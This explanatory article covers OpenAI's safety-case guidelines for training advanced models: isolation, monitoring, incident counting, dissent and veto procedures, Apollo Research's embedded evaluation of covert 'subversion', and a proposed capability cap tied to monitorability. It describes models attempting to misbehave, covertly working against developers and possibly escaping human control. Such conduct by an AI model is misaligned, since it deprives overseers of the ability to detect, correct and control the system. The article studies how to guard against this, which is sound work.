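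OpenAI's guidelines combine all four kinds of argument. Isolation supports the claim that a model can't reach the internet. Better training data and scoring are supposed to give it the intended goals. Tests and live monitoring provide evidence about how often it misbehaves. Developers must also list the remaining risks, which thezvi calls a worrying "enumeration pattern". He thinks the guidelines are a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

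He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would make the failure rate much more informative. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, a developer who counts only the successful ones will see about one in 100, and may not notice that attempts are becoming more common.

A team that makes the safety case for its own system may look harder for reassurance than for problems. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises this concern, and OpenAI's guidelines partly address it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, someone from another team must write a dissenting report, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. The company must be ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. Runs also pause automatically if nobody responds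 to a priority alert in time. That rule would have reduced the discretion that OpenAI's staff used in June 2026 when they let a suspicious test continue.

Outside groups have begun to check parts of the argument. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that a team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, in which models covertly work against their developers. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it.

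Much of the argument depends on the claim about detection, because a record of internal use without subversion would mean little if people couldn't recognise subversion. The tests and the internal record could support an upper bound on the rate of subversion, but only for models and conditions like those Apollo examines. The claim about training, which concerns the models' goals, is the hardest to establish because a reward can have effects nobody intended.

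By November 2026, OpenAI had moved from relying on isolation alone to using several layers of protection. During training, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's goals. Once people use the model for real work, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. The safety argument therefore depends less on what the model can't do and more on what it will try to do, at a stage when the model has more options and a mistake can affect more people.

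On 1 December, InfoCom reported that OpenAI had proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's leaders argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Under the proposal, companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each set threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the model. Society could raise the limits as safety methods improved.

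OpenAI suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that averages 3 bits of surprise per word or word fragment has a perplexity of 2^3, or 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much harder to understand or supervise without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone, which is one reason OpenAI would combine it with other tests.
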